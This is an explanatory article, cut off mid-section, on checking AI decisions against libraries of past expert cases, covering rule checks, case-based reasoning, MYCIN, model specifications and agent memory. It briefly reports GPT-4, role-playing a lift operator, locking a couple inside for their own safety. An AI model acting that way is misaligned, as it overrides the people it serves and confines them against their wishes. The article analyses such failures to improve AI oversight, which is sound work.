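# Using past cases of expert behaviour to validate AI decisions

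## What rule checks miss and what past expert cases add

Validation against past expert cases means comparing an AI system's decisions with those human experts made in similar situations. It supplements the more familiar rule check, in which a program tests each decision against written conditions. The approach draws on research into testing expert systems, which were programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied hand-written rules to problems such as choosing an antibiotic. It also draws on case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program handles a new problem by retrieving an old one. Courts in common-law countries have reasoned from past decisions for far longer.

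An invented example from air traffic control shows what past cases can add to a rule check. Two airliners are flying at the same altitude on crossing tracks. Controllers must keep them at least five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) apart, and an AI system proposes turning one of them to the right. A program projects both tracks, finds that the gap never falls below the minimum, and approves the turn. The separation rule doesn't account for how busy the controller is, yet controllers have rejected similar turns when their sector, the block of airspace that one team handles, was busy. Their records may not give the reason. A plausible one is that a turned aircraft needs watching and then a second instruction to bring it back on course, and a busy controller has little time for either.

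The program that measures the gap performs a rule-based check, which tests whether a decision satisfies a written condition. Each earlier rejection belongs to a case, a record of a situation and what an expert decided in it, with the reasons and outcome if anyone noted them. The recorded decision is the part of the case that states what the controller decided, separate from the facts about the aircraft and the traffic. Cases are stored in a case library, and retrieval means selecting the cases most comparable to the decision under review. A precedent is a retrieved case that a reviewer accepts as relevant to that decision.

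### Verification and validation

Verifying a system means establishing that it meets its formal specification, while validating it means judging whether its decisions are right for its purpose. Writers on expert systems often drew the line a little differently. *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, treats verification as the part of validation that deals with formally defined properties. In practice, according to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a verification test returns yes or no, while the results of an evaluation need interpretation. Somebody has to decide whether agreement with experts on, say, 80 percent of test cases is good enough.

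Verification can be thorough, within limits. A tool can search a set of rules for contradictions without any knowledge of the subject. In one of Preece's examples, one rule makes every teaching assistant a member of staff, another makes every enrolled teaching assistant a student, and the experts have declared that nobody can be both. The tool detects that an enrolled teaching assistant would be both. It can also find some gaps, where an input that the experts consider possible leads to no conclusion. But a set of rules can be consistent and complete and still give bad advice.

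Preece and colleagues tested three kinds of checking tool on GIBUS, a system of 207 rules that supervised satellite batteries. They planted about 25 plausible faults in each of three copies, then ran a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a tool that tried the system on test cases. Each tool found faults that the other two missed. They used the original GIBUS in place of human experts, so the result shows that test cases catch departures from a system already known to be good, but such a system is usually not available for comparison.

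The five-mile check on the aircraft is like verification, though it tests a single decision rather than a whole system. Judging whether the turn is sensible for that controller at that moment is validation.

### How case-based reasoning works

*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) sets out the cycle that the field still uses as its standard description. A program that produced its own turns for aircraft would go through the cycle as follows.

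1. **Retrieve.** The program describes the new situation by the features that matter, such as the angle at which the tracks cross and the amount of traffic, and selects the most similar stored case or cases.
2. **Reuse.** It takes the old solution and copies it, or alters it to fit the differences. Faster aircraft might need an earlier turn.
3. **Revise.** It tests the proposed solution, in the real world or before an expert, and repairs it if it fails.
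4. **Retain.** It stores whatever part of the experience is likely to help with later problems.

The method assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that future problems will resemble past ones, as Leake (1996) states in *CBR in Context*. Where either assumption fails, an old case is a poor guide.

Checking somebody else's decision uses past cases differently from solving a problem. Leake separates problem-solving systems, which use old cases to suggest a solution, from interpretive systems, which use them as reference points for judging something new. An interpretive system identifies the relevant features of the new situation, retrieves past cases, compares them with the new situation to see which classification fits, and saves the result. *Analogy-Based and Case-Based Reasoning* (Voskoglou and Salem, 2014) lists evaluating a solution among the uses of the interpretive style.

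A checker mostly avoids having to adapt old solutions to new circumstances, which Leake called a central open challenge for the field, because the proposal it receives is already complete. But it has to compare decisions as well as situations. For example, it must judge whether a turn of 20 degrees is the same decision as the turn of 30 degrees that a controller refused last month. It also has to look beyond the first good match. A program searching for a workable turn can use one successful case, but a checker that stopped there would approve anything that one expert once did. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) describes an early legal program, HYPO, that avoided this problem. Given a dispute over trade secrets, HYPO selected the best past cases for each side and built arguments and rebuttals from them.

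If the retain step adds the AI's own approved decisions to the library as though experts had made them, later checks will partly compare the AI with itself.

### Where written rules run out

Companies that train language models now write constitutions or model specifications, which describe how the models should behave. Two studies from 2025 examined these documents, and their findings match what lawyers have long known about statutes.

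Some rules contain terms that nobody has precisely defined. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues took 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, rephrased them as plain rules, and had five open-weight language models judge whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of them.

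A single dissenter is enough to count in those figures, so they say little about how deep the disagreement went. For that He and colleagues used entropy:

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

Here *P(y)* is the share of judges who return verdict *y*. Entropy is zero when all the judges agree. With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97. On the five most disputed rules, average entropy was highest or nearly highest among judges given no instruction on how to read the rule. Many instructions given to all the judges, such as to read the rule narrowly, lowered it. This suggests that the wording of the rules causes some of the disagreement, as well as any carelessness by the judges.

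Other rules are applied to situations that their writers did not foresee. In a dialogue reported by He and colleagues, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Passengers had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. One conversation with an old model is no evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that a decision can follow from the text of a rule and still be one that no competent lift operator would make.

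The gap is harder to see when every available decision passes the check. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a user in a dangerous area who asks how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models tested refused to explain how to make a firearm, and all passed the check against OpenAI's published specification, even though some also suggested lawful ways of staying safe and others just refused. The aircraft turn is another example, because the separation rule is precise but doesn't cover workload.

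Rules can also conflict. OpenAI's specification required models to assume the best intentions of users and also to withhold dangerous help, and for some requests any answer breaks one of these rules. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and had three language models judge the answers of five OpenAI models. The judges flagged all five answers for 1.1 percent of a random sample of the requests, and for 5.1 percent of the requests on which the five models disagreed sharply. When answers differ widely and none passes, the problem is most likely in the specification.

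These percentages come from requests designed to cause trouble, and would be different in ordinary use. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for full agreement), was also only 0.42, so many verdicts depended on which model was judging. This is a second problem for anyone who hopes to rely on a rule-based check alone, because once a rule needs interpretation, the check no longer gives the clear yes or no that made it attractive.

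### What rules do better

Rules are still needed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving from training Claude on a simple list of principles towards teaching it the reasons behind them. Anthropic nevertheless writes in the new constitution that clear rules offer transparency and predictability in advance, make violations easier to identify, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate.

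Rule checks also need few resources. The five-mile check requires only two projected tracks and a comparison between two numbers, while comparing a decision with past cases requires a library of cases, a measure of similarity and experts' time.

Above all, a rule can forbid an action outright, even one that nobody has ever taken. Preece gives the example of a spacecraft system that might open an airlock door when it is not known that everyone aboard is wearing a spacesuit. A library of real decisions may well contain no case of an astronaut refusing to do that, because the situation never arose, but a single rule can forbid it. Similarly, a turn that leaves four miles between two aircraft fails the separation rule, no matter how many controllers have made such a turn without incident.

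### What a past case adds

A case can show how people applied a vague rule to actual facts. Leake's example is a tax lawyer who wants a "home office" deduction for a client. The lawyer argues that the client's situation is closer to similar claims that succeeded than to those that failed. Each decided claim narrows the readings of the rule that a court will accept, even though the wording stays the same. There is some experimental support for this outside the courts. Rissland and colleagues describe SIROCCO, a program that retrieved past cases and principles to help with problems in engineering ethics. By running it with and without its case knowledge, its developer showed that past decisions helped clarify what the general principles meant.

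Past cases also show what experts treat as normal. If controllers nearly always solve a given conflict in a busy sector by changing an aircraft's altitude, a proposal to turn it is unusual and worth a second look. But this is far from proof that the turn is bad, because experts can act out of habit and a new solution may be better than the usual one.

Past cases are hardest to replace with rules when they provide evidence of considerations that no rule mentions. Leake notes that it can be difficult to get rules out of experts, and that the resulting rules are not guaranteed to be enough to describe expert performance. The same experts are often eager to tell their "war stories". These stories can preserve concerns that nobody has yet put in general terms, including those that lead experts to depart from protocol. However, Voskoglou and Salem point out that a typical case does not record the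 expert's reasoning, which remains only implicit in the solution. The rejected turns suggest that something about busy sectors mattered to the controllers, but a reviewer cannot learn what it was from the turns alone.

### What an expert did and what was right

Testing against past cases came before the formal checking of rule sets. According to Preece, developers before 1982 typically validated an expert system by running test cases and evaluating the output. That year, a group at Stanford built what is generally believed to be the first tool that searched a rule set for conflicts and omissions, and most research over the following decade went in that direction. Testing with cases had already missed flaws in XCON, a program that configured computer orders. The test cases in its first evaluation covered too little, and the flaws later caused trouble in use.

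The best-documented early example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating serious infections. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a later chapter on the project, recounts that MYCIN's developers had run perhaps a hundred patient cases through it by 1973. The chapter also recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change, to check that fixing one problem has not made the advice worse elsewhere. Later researchers developed this practice into a permanent store of expert judgments, called the validation knowledge base. Checking a decision in a new situation is harder than rerunning an old case, which has a recorded answer. No case in the library matches the new situation exactly, so someone must decide which cases are similar enough to use.

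MYCIN's developers also had to decide what counted as a right answer. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight outside specialists rated ten prescriptions for each of ten past meningitis patients, without knowing who had written them or that one author was a program. The specialists judged 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5 percent for five specialists on the Stanford faculty. A medical student scored 30 percent, so the ratings separated strong prescribers from weak ones. However, *The Problem of Evaluation* later found that any two raters would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten.

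The developers therefore used agreement with experts as the standard, and they openly acknowledged that advice matching the specialists' opinion passed even where that opinion later proved mistaken. They had good reason not to use outcomes, since patients sometimes die despite the best available treatment or recover despite receiving the wrong drug. However, the check cannot detect an error that the experts share.

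A past decision shows what an expert did, but not whether the expert was right, as the same ten patients illustrate. The physicians who treated them covered every treatable infection. In eight of the ten cases, though, they gave two or three drugs, and Yu and colleagues judged that in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. Broad treatment can be defensible until the laboratory identifies the organism, but it also exposes the patient to more side effects. A case library drawn from that hospital's charts would have recorded those prescriptions as expert decisions, and a program that recommended one sufficient drug would have looked like the outlier.

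## Collecting expert cases and keeping them up to date

The cases in a library can be records of real work, expert panels' answers to set problems, or constructed variations on real cases. Panels and constructed cases can correct for the habits of a single workplace, but they have their own problems.

### Where the cases come from

Records of real work are the easiest expert cases to collect. An air traffic control centre already keeps radar tracks and radio recordings, so somebody only has to extract the decisions and remove personal details. The controllers also made those decisions while watching other aircraft and facing real consequences for mistakes, conditions that an exercise cannot fully reproduce.

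The main weakness of records is incomplete coverage. In *A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel (2002) grant that running a system under actual conditions is the best way to predict its validity, but they ask how anyone can be sure that the system will then meet every situation it may reasonably have to handle. The same doubt applies to a library of records. If a certain kind of radio failure happens about once in ten years, five years of records are more likely to miss it than to include it.

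Developers can fill such gaps by describing a situation to a panel of experts and asking what each would do. They can also ask for reasons and see where the experts disagree. This takes a lot of expert time. In the wine-choosing experiment described below, one expert had to give 150 responses in a session of 28 problems, because the panel rated answers as well as proposing them. The conditions are also artificial. A panel member sees only what the problem describes and has no other traffic to handle, so a controller who would refuse the turn in a busy sector might accept it at a desk.

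Much depends on who or what writes the problems. Knauf and colleagues generate them from the rules of the system under test. For every number in a rule's conditions, such as the five-mile minimum, their program creates test values at that number and slightly above and below it. This is a good way to find mistakes at the boundaries. But where a conclusion does not depend on some input, the program leaves that input at its normal value. If no rule mentioned workload, no problem would describe a sector busier than normal, and the panel would never see the situation in which controllers refuse the turn. This is a serious limitation for a check that is supposed to find what the rules leave out.

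A constructed variation changes one detail of a real case, for example by moving the same two aircraft into a quiet sector. If experts refuse the turn in the busy version and accept it in the quiet one, the amount of traffic probably explains the difference. Real records rarely contain such a pair. A language model can write variations quickly, and Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 for this in *Case Repositories*. However, experts still have to judge each new situation because nobody has faced it before. The model may also write one that makes no sense, and according to the team's project page at the University of Washington, the wrong combination of case and detail can produce a confusing result. Variations also stay close to the original cases, so a kind of emergency that is missing from the originals will usually be missing from the variations.

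### What to record

The table lists the fields that a case needs, using an invented record of one refused turn.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known at the time | Both tracks, the traffic and the weather, as the controller saw them | Later information makes a sensible decision look foolish |
| Decision | Refused a 30-degree right turn and had one aircraft descend | A reviewer has nothing to compare the proposal with |
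| Expert | A code for the controller, with years of experience | Ten decisions by one person look like ten opinions |
| Reasons | No time to bring the aircraft back on course | Nobody can tell whether the reason still applies |
| Certainty | Fairly sure | A guess counts as much as a firm judgment |
| Dissent | A colleague would have accepted the turn | A disputed decision looks settled |
| Outcome | Separation kept, two minutes' delay | Mistakes that all the experts share stay hidden |
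| Date | The day, with the rules and tools then in use | An outdated decision looks current |

The first field is easy to get wrong when somebody compiles the case afterwards. Suppose a doctor prescribes a broad antibiotic and the laboratory result arrives two days later. If the record includes that result, a sensible prescription looks excessive.

Recording each expert's identity makes it possible to use a library to estimate how competent each expert is and whether that competence is rising or falling. Knauf, Tsuruta and colleagues (2004) propose this in *The Power of Experience*, but advise discretion because the data may be incomplete or unrepresentative. They also want to keep the work of experts who drop out halfway through a session. They count any missing evidence of such an expert's competence as zero, because they think overrating an expert does more harm than underrating one.

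### The validation knowledge base

The most fully described early library of this kind is the validation knowledge base, which Setsuo Tsuruta and co-workers proposed in 2000 for commercial systems. *Towards Reducing Human Involvement in Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez, 2005) made it part of a general procedure for testing rule-based systems. A panel solves a set of test problems, then rates all the solutions, including the system's, without knowing who proposed them. MYCIN's evaluators had used separate groups of specialists to prescribe and to rate.

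After each session the developers store the best-rated solution to every problem as a record with eight parts:

$$[\,t,\; E_K,\; E_I,\; sol,\; r,\; c,\; \tau,\; D\,]$$

Here *t* is the test problem and *sol* is the solution that received the most approval. *E<sub>K</sub>* lists the experts who proposed it and *E<sub>I</sub>* the experts who rated it. *r* holds their ratings, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and *c* records whether each rater felt certain, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The time stamp *τ* identifies the session, and *D* is an informal description of the subject area. The record covers most of the fields in the table above, but it has no field for reasons or outcomes.

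The published records from the wine experiment show why the ratings are worth keeping. For the second test dinner, experts 1 and 3 proposed wine 7, and it became the stored answer. But only expert 3 rated it correct, while expert 1 marked down their own suggestion, though they weren't certain. A reviewer who saw only that wine 7 was the best-rated solution would think it had far more support than it did.

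#### How old answers re-enter new tests

When the developers retest the system, a program generates a large set of problems from the current rules. It adds the stored records whose problems also appear in that set, then cuts the pool to a manageable number. The panel does not have to solve problems that came from the library, which already holds answers to them. The experts still rate each stored answer afresh, unless it is identical to the system's answer, which they rate anyway. They do not see the old ratings or who proposed the solution.

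Knauf and colleagues give two reasons for rating old answers again. First, knowledge or circumstances may have changed since the last session. Second, people will base commercial and political decisions on the results, and somebody has to be responsible for them. The current panel cannot take responsibility for ratings it had no chance to change.

Knauf and colleagues measure the benefit with two formulas. Suppose that a session has 28 test problems and the library already holds solutions to 21 of them. Then

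$$\text{workload reduction} = \frac{21}{28} = 0.75 \qquad\qquad \text{expertise gain} = \frac{28}{28-21} = 4$$

The first figure is the share of problems that the experts need not solve. The second, the expertise gain, is the number of problems in the session for each one they do solve. Despite its name, the gain does not measure whether the stored answers are good, because it is calculated from the first figure alone, as 1/(1 − 0.75). It is undefined when the library covers every problem.

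The saving in expert work is also less than 0.75, because experts still have to rate answers. In the last wine session, one expert gave 28 solutions and 122 ratings. Sparing that expert 21 solutions would have removed 14 percent of the 150 responses, but probably a larger share of the time, since solving a problem takes longer than marking an answer right or wrong.

#### Stand-ins for absent experts

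The library keeps only the best-rated answers, so it can lose an unusual but excellent one. Partly for this reason, the developers added a software agent for each expert, which could also replace that expert for a session.

1. If its expert has solved the problem before, it gives the expert's latest solution.
2. If not, it looks at everyone who has solved the problem and picks the person who has most often given the same answers as its expert in the same sessions. It gives that person's latest solution.
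3. If there is no such person, it answers "unknown".

It produces ratings in the same way. One weakness is that step 2 counts shared answers instead of calculating a rate of agreement, so an expert who attended every session can rank as "most similar" ahead of a newcomer who agreed every time.

The first version of the agent assumed that each problem had a single correct solution. If its expert had once proposed a wine for a problem, the agent rated every other wine incorrect. The developers dropped this assumption after the experiment, because an expert may have a favourite and still accept alternatives. For example, Expert 1 proposed wine 2 for the second dinner in the third session. In the fourth session, the expert proposed a different wine but still rated wine 2 correct. The full range of answers that a panel would accept is called the admissible set.

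#### The wine experiment

Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez, in *Towards Modeling Human Expertise*, report how the library and the agents performed with a system for choosing wine. They picked this subject because they needed experts who would take part for fun. The system used 45 rules to recommend one of 24 kinds of wine based on the main course, how it was cooked, and whether the style was Asian or Western. A program generated 145 possible test cases and reduced them to 42. Three experts worked through four sessions of 28 cases each, with many cases repeated. From the second session on, an agent stood in for one of the experts, who still answered so that the developers could compare their answers.

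| | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases already in the library | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| Cases where the library added an answer not already up for rating | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Cases where that answer won | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cases that gained a new best answer | 7 | 16 | 17 |
| Agent gave the same solution as its expert | 3 of 14 | 17 of 28 | 8 of 28 |
| Agent gave the same rating as its expert | 24 of 49 | 61 of 98 | 82 of 122 |
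| All agent responses that matched | 43% | 62% | 60% |

In the last session, the library supplied the winning answer in 2 of the 28 overlapping cases (about 7 percent). Nobody on the current panel had proposed these answers, so the old sessions contributed something. But in 22 cases, the panel rated an extra answer that did not win.

The 60 percent for the agents is less impressive than it looks because most of the responses were ratings with two possible values, and random guessing would match about half of those. Of the 24 ratings that Knauf and colleagues print from the third session, the agent matched 17, while answering "incorrect" every time would have matched 16. When the agent had to name a wine in the last session, it matched its expert in only 8 of 28 cases.

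The share of new best answers rose from 50 to 61 percent as the library filled up, although the developers had expected it to fall. They concluded that in interesting subjects both the knowledge and people's understanding of it change over time. This is true of many subjects, but it is a weak explanation here because all four sessions took place within several days. Knauf and colleagues also mention that the experts changed their minds on a remarkable number of cases, partly because the right wine often depends on more than the three inputs. This explanation fits the short timespan better. It also means that a new answer doesn't always show that the old one is out of date, because the case description may leave out something that matters.

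Another limitation of the design was that the library could only help with problems identical to earlier ones. Knauf and Tsuruta (2006), in *A Case-Based Approach to Explore Validation Experience*, note that identical problems rarely recur outside toy applications. They propose a weighted vote among the seven most similar cases, with the time stamp counting as part of the similarity.

### Building a library from a few real cases

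Feng and colleagues developed a four-step process for building a library to guide how AI systems answer sensitive questions, and they tried out the process on legal advice.

1. **Collect seed cases.** The team gathered 33 questions, many from a legal advice forum on Reddit and others from case studies and case law. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should be.
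2. **Ask experts what matters.** In six online workshops, 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers, discussed which kinds of AI response would be appropriate and which facts this depended on. The five kinds ranged from a refusal to a specific answer with facts. For the game company, the relevant facts included whether children played the games and whether the advertisers collected data too.
3. **Generate variations.** GPT-4 rewrote a seed case along one of these dimensions. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company.
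4. **Collect judgments.** Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of response would be, on scales from 1 to 5. They can also repair variations that make no sense.

The stored judgments therefore come from the public, while the lawyers only supply the dimensions. Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington chose this deliberately, arguing on the project page that people who disagree about values can still accept a decision if they consider the process behind it legitimate. Asking the public is a reasonable way to settle how a public chatbot should behave. It doesn't establish what a competent lawyer would do, because a member of the public may approve of a confident answer without noticing that it gets the law wrong.

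Validating decisions against expertise would require lawyers to make the judgments in step 4 as well, which would be expensive. Three variations on each of five dimensions turn 33 seed cases into 495 new cases, and five kinds of response to each new case make 2,475 responses to judge. A developer with a limited budget would do better to generate variations only where experts have already disagreed or where there are few real records.

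### Cases that contradict their neighbours

Some cases in a library will be wrong. A standard way to find them is to hide each case in turn, predict its decision from the most similar remaining cases, and delete it if the prediction fails. *Blame-Based Noise Reduction* (Pasquier, Delany and Cunningham, 2005) instead proposes deleting the cases that cause wrong predictions about others, so an unusual case can stay if it causes no errors. The idea came from work on a spam filter, where some stored emails led the program to misclassify new ones.

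Both methods are dangerous for a library of expert decisions if they run automatically. Suppose the library holds nine approvals and one refusal of very similar turns, and nobody recorded the traffic. The standard method deletes the refusal because it contradicts its neighbours. But the refusal may have been the only decision made in a busy sector, and so the only evidence that traffic matters. A contradiction is a good reason to ask the controller what was different that day. If the answer is "nothing", the case may be a mistake or an honest disagreement. An honest disagreement belongs in the dissent field.

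### Deleting cases without losing coverage

Large libraries also contain many cases that add little. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, worked out which ones a problem-solving program can lose without becoming unable to solve some problems. Nobody can list all future problems, so they treat the library *C* itself as a sample of them. For each case *c* they define

$$\text{Coverage}(c)=\{c' \in C : c \text{ can be adapted to solve } c'\}$$

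$$\text{Reachable}(c)=\{c' \in C : c' \text{ can be adapted to solve } c\}$$

Footprint deletion sorts cases into four types to decide which to remove first. A case is pivotal if no other case can solve it. A case is auxiliary if a single other case covers every problem it covers. Support cases come in groups whose members all cover the same problems, so the program needs only one from each group. Spanning cases link areas that other cases already cover, and become important only if those cases are removed. The method removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only as a last resort.

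Smyth and Keane tested footprint deletion on a program that valued houses. They started with 50 cases, which could solve all 160 test problems, though 27 of them would have been enough. They then let the library grow to at most 75 cases. With footprint deletion, the program could still solve every problem at the end. Its ability fell to 86 percent of the original level when they deleted cases at random, and to 80 percent when they deleted the cases that saved the least computing time.

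The method relies on the library resembling future problems, but records of real work often don't, because they lack rare situations. Leake and Wilson (2000) add in *Remembering Why to Remember* that a compact library with good coverage does not always perform well, especially when some kinds of problem are much more common than others. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* shows that footprint deletion is also sensitive to noisy cases. This makes sense, because a badly recorded case may resemble nothing else in the library and so look pivotal.

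Removing duplicate cases can also discard evidence that a reviewer needs. If three controllers independently refused the same turn, one of their cases is enough for a problem-solving program, but a reviewer needs to know that there were three. Filters on new cases raise the same problem. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes adding a case only if a weighted sum of its novelty, effectiveness and generality passes a threshold. A third identical refusal would score low on novelty, even though it strengthens the evidence that controllers normally refuse that turn. If the collection must be reduced to save storage or search time, each remaining case should at least record how many decisions it represents and how many different experts made them.

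### Retiring cases when rules or tools change

Some cases were right when experts decided them but are no longer a good guide. Suppose that the control centre installs a tool that follows every turned aircraft and prompts the controller to bring it back on course. Cases in which controllers refused to turn an aircraft because they lacked time would then carry less weight, while refusals because of a thunderstorm would be as good a guide as before. A reviewer can tell these refusals apart only if the cases include reasons, and can find the affected cases quickly only if they list the tools in use at the time.

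Age alone is a poor guide to which cases to remove. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model programs that carry out long tasks and remember earlier ones, warns that fixed rules for forgetting can discard information that is important but seldom needed. It cites experiments in which letting memories fade on a forgetting curve saved space and time but substantially reduced performance. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) scores records on many features, and the simplest version of its score penalises records that are old, unused, redundant or failed. In an expert library, that score would penalise the instructions for a once-in-a-decade radio failure because they would be both old and unused.

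New information often undermines old cases without mentioning them. The notice announcing the new tool, for example, wouldn't list the refusals that the tool affects. The benchmark *STALE* (2026) tests whether language models can detect this kind of implicit change, which earlier memory tests rarely isolated. Until models can do so reliably, whoever changes a rule or tool should also be responsible for searching the library for cases that relied on the old one.

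Knauf and colleagues changed their position on whether to delete outdated cases. In 2004, they wrote that deletion should be "even prohibited", since each record carries its date and context and the next panel would reject anything invalid. A year later, after the wine experiment, they recommended removing entries that had received poor ratings over a long period. The two positions are compatible if the checker stops retrieving a removed case but an archive keeps it. Investigators may need the old case to judge a decision made under the old rules. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) likewise recommends that both keeping and deleting memories be open to audit and reversible where possible.

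Some cases can stay in use if a warning is attached. Ihrig and Kambhampati's *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* describes a planning program that adds such warnings automatically. In their example, an old plan for flying one package to an airport fails when a second package is waiting somewhere off the plane's route. The program works out which condition caused the failure, stores it with the old case, and adds a new case that handles both packages. When the condition recurs, the program uses the new case. A reviewer could similarly keep the refused turns, with a note that they apply only where controllers lack the new tool.

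### Decisions that an AI influenced

As experts start working with AI systems, more of their recorded decisions will have started as AI suggestions. If a controller accepts a proposed turn because it looks reasonable and the sector is busy, the turn is recorded as an expert's choice, and the AI's suggestion becomes a precedent.

Experiments on language models that learn from their own stored work give some idea of the danger. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One answered questions about patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with a library of 100 or 180 examples. The study compared leaving the library alone, adding everything the program did, and adding only work that passed a check.

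| | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library left alone | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything added | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Added if a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Added if it matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. Adding everything to the library made two of the programs clearly worse, because they copied their earlier mistakes and then stored the copies. Strict selection helped all three programs. The researchers simulated a human reviewer for this by comparing each result with the correct answer, and a real reviewer would do less well. Approval by a language model was not a safe replacement, since the program in the driving task did worse with it than with a library that never grew.

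Deleting records that had led to poor results helped too, but again only with a reliable judge. With the strict check, deletion raised success on network attacks from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When a language model was the judge, deletion lowered success from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. Xiong and colleagues attribute such losses to the model sometimes removing useful examples.

None of these programs had a human expert who approved its suggestions, and an attentive expert would stop some of the errors. But readers of the library can't tell attentive approval from a quick click without a record of how the decision was made. Each case should therefore state whether an AI made a suggestion, what it was, whether the expert saw it before deciding, and whether the expert changed it. Responses from software stand-ins, such as the wine experts' agents, should also be labelled and never appear under the expert's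 name.

A reviewer can then give less weight to cases in which the controller had already seen the AI's suggestion. If 40 past decisions support a proposed turn, but in 35 of them the controller had first seen the same suggestion from the same AI, only the other five support it independently. A case in which the controller saw the suggestion and rejected it is especially informative, because accepting it would have been easier. To keep collecting independent cases, a centre can have controllers write down their own decision before the AI's proposal appears, at least for a sample of conflicts.

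## Why a record of expert actions does not show the expert's strategy

Even a library of independent, carefully dated decisions mostly records what experts did. Their actions depend on adaptive strategies, which are ways of working that they adjust to the situation, including justified departures from procedure. Suppose a controller turned an aircraft on Monday and refused an almost identical turn on Tuesday. The controller may have applied one consistent strategy to different conditions, or made a mistake on one of the days. A reviewer needs to know which before using either case to judge a new turn.

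### Deliberate departures from procedure

Hospital trauma teams treat badly injured patients according to a detailed written standard, so an observer can note every step that departs from it. *Deviations from protocol in a complex trauma environment* (Kahol, Vankipuram and colleagues, 2011) records these departures in ten cases at a unit in Phoenix, Arizona. *Understanding Adaptive Behaviors in Complex Clinical Environments* (Vankipuram, 2012) describes those cases more fully and adds another twenty.

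In the first ten cases, the teams departed from the standard an average of 14 times per case when the patient was in critical condition and 7.5 times otherwise. Only about 26 percent of the departures were errors. Kahol and colleagues conclude that experts' departures were a mixture of errors and innovations, while novices' were mostly errors. In Vankipuram's slightly different account of the same cases, the attending surgeons, the fully qualified doctors in charge, made no errors. The two accounts may define experts and novices differently.

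Across all thirty cases, Vankipuram sorted 161 departures into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Disrupts the work, compromises care or forces the team to repeat a step | A junior doctor tried to remove the spine board before anyone had ruled out a spinal injury |
| Innovation | A new step that may help the patient or the team | With no interpreter available, the team asked the patient's sibling to translate |
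| Proactive | Prepares for a later need or prevents an error | A technician set up the x-ray board before the patient arrived |
| Reactive | Responds to something unexpected | A doctor ordered a further scan after an inconclusive x-ray |

Attending surgeons made 44 percent of the innovations, and junior residents, who were early in their specialist training, made 7 percent. Junior residents also made 64 percent of the errors. That figure is their share of everyone's errors, so it doesn't show that most of their own departures were errors. The numbers are also small, since the percentages for innovations would fit a total of just 27.

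Errors occurred at every stage of the procedure, but innovations occurred only after the primary survey, the first check for immediate threats to life. Vankipuram attributes this to experts choosing to depart from the standard only where it leaves room for judgment.

Hindsight can bias these labels. In the ten-case study, a departure counted as an error or an innovation depending on its potential effect on the patient's outcome, and Vankipuram later acknowledged that such effects are difficult to trace in critical care. The revised definitions rely more on the standard, but results still influence them. For example, one resident examined an injured leg for less than 15 seconds and ordered an x-ray of it along with the routine ones. Vankipuram classed this as an innovation because it worked out well and the team got the results sooner. If the patient had deteriorated during those seconds,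 the same examination might have counted as an error. A fairer label would depend only on what the resident knew at the time.

Two other observers classified 38 departures from written descriptions, and they agreed substantially on the four types but disagreed about some cases. In one, a team discovered that a patient might have tuberculosis, and the attending surgeon asked a nurse whether there was a protocol to follow. Vankipuram had called this proactive, one observer called it an innovation and the other called it reactive. A reviewer of AI decisions could accept that disagreement, because under all three labels the question is legitimate. A split between "error" and "innovation" would be much more serious, because the same case would count both for and against a proposal.

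Justified departures can also be rare. *Ambulance professionals' adaptations in prehospital services* found that ambulance staff seldom broke protocol on purpose, but that doing so was important in some urgent cases. During one birth in an ambulance, a mask failed to deliver air, so a staff member gave mouth-to-mouth ventilation instead. A system that automatically deletes contradictory cases could easily remove this one.

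### Changes of method under pressure

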